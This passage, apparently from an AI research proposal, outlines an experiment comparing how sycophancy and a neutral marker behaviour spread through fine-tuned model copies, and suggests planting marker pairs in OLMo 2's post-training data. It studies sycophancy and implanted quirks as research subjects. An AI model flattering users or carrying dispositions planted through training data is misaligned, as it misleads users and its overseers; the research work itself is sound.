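A second set of copies would go through the same steps, with sycophancy in place of the marker. If sycophancy still spread further than the marker at the same starting rate and prior pressure, something else about the behaviour would have to be the cause, such as its dependence on what the user says. Repeating the experiment with several marker words, system prompts and training methods would guard against the problems found by Nief et al. and Szablewski et al.

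Finding no difference would be harder to interpret, because a short DPO run may create a much shallower disposition than real refusal training. Researchers could instead add the marker pairs to a model's original post-training data. Szablewski and colleagues have already done the same for their three quirks, using the public DPO data for OLMo 2.
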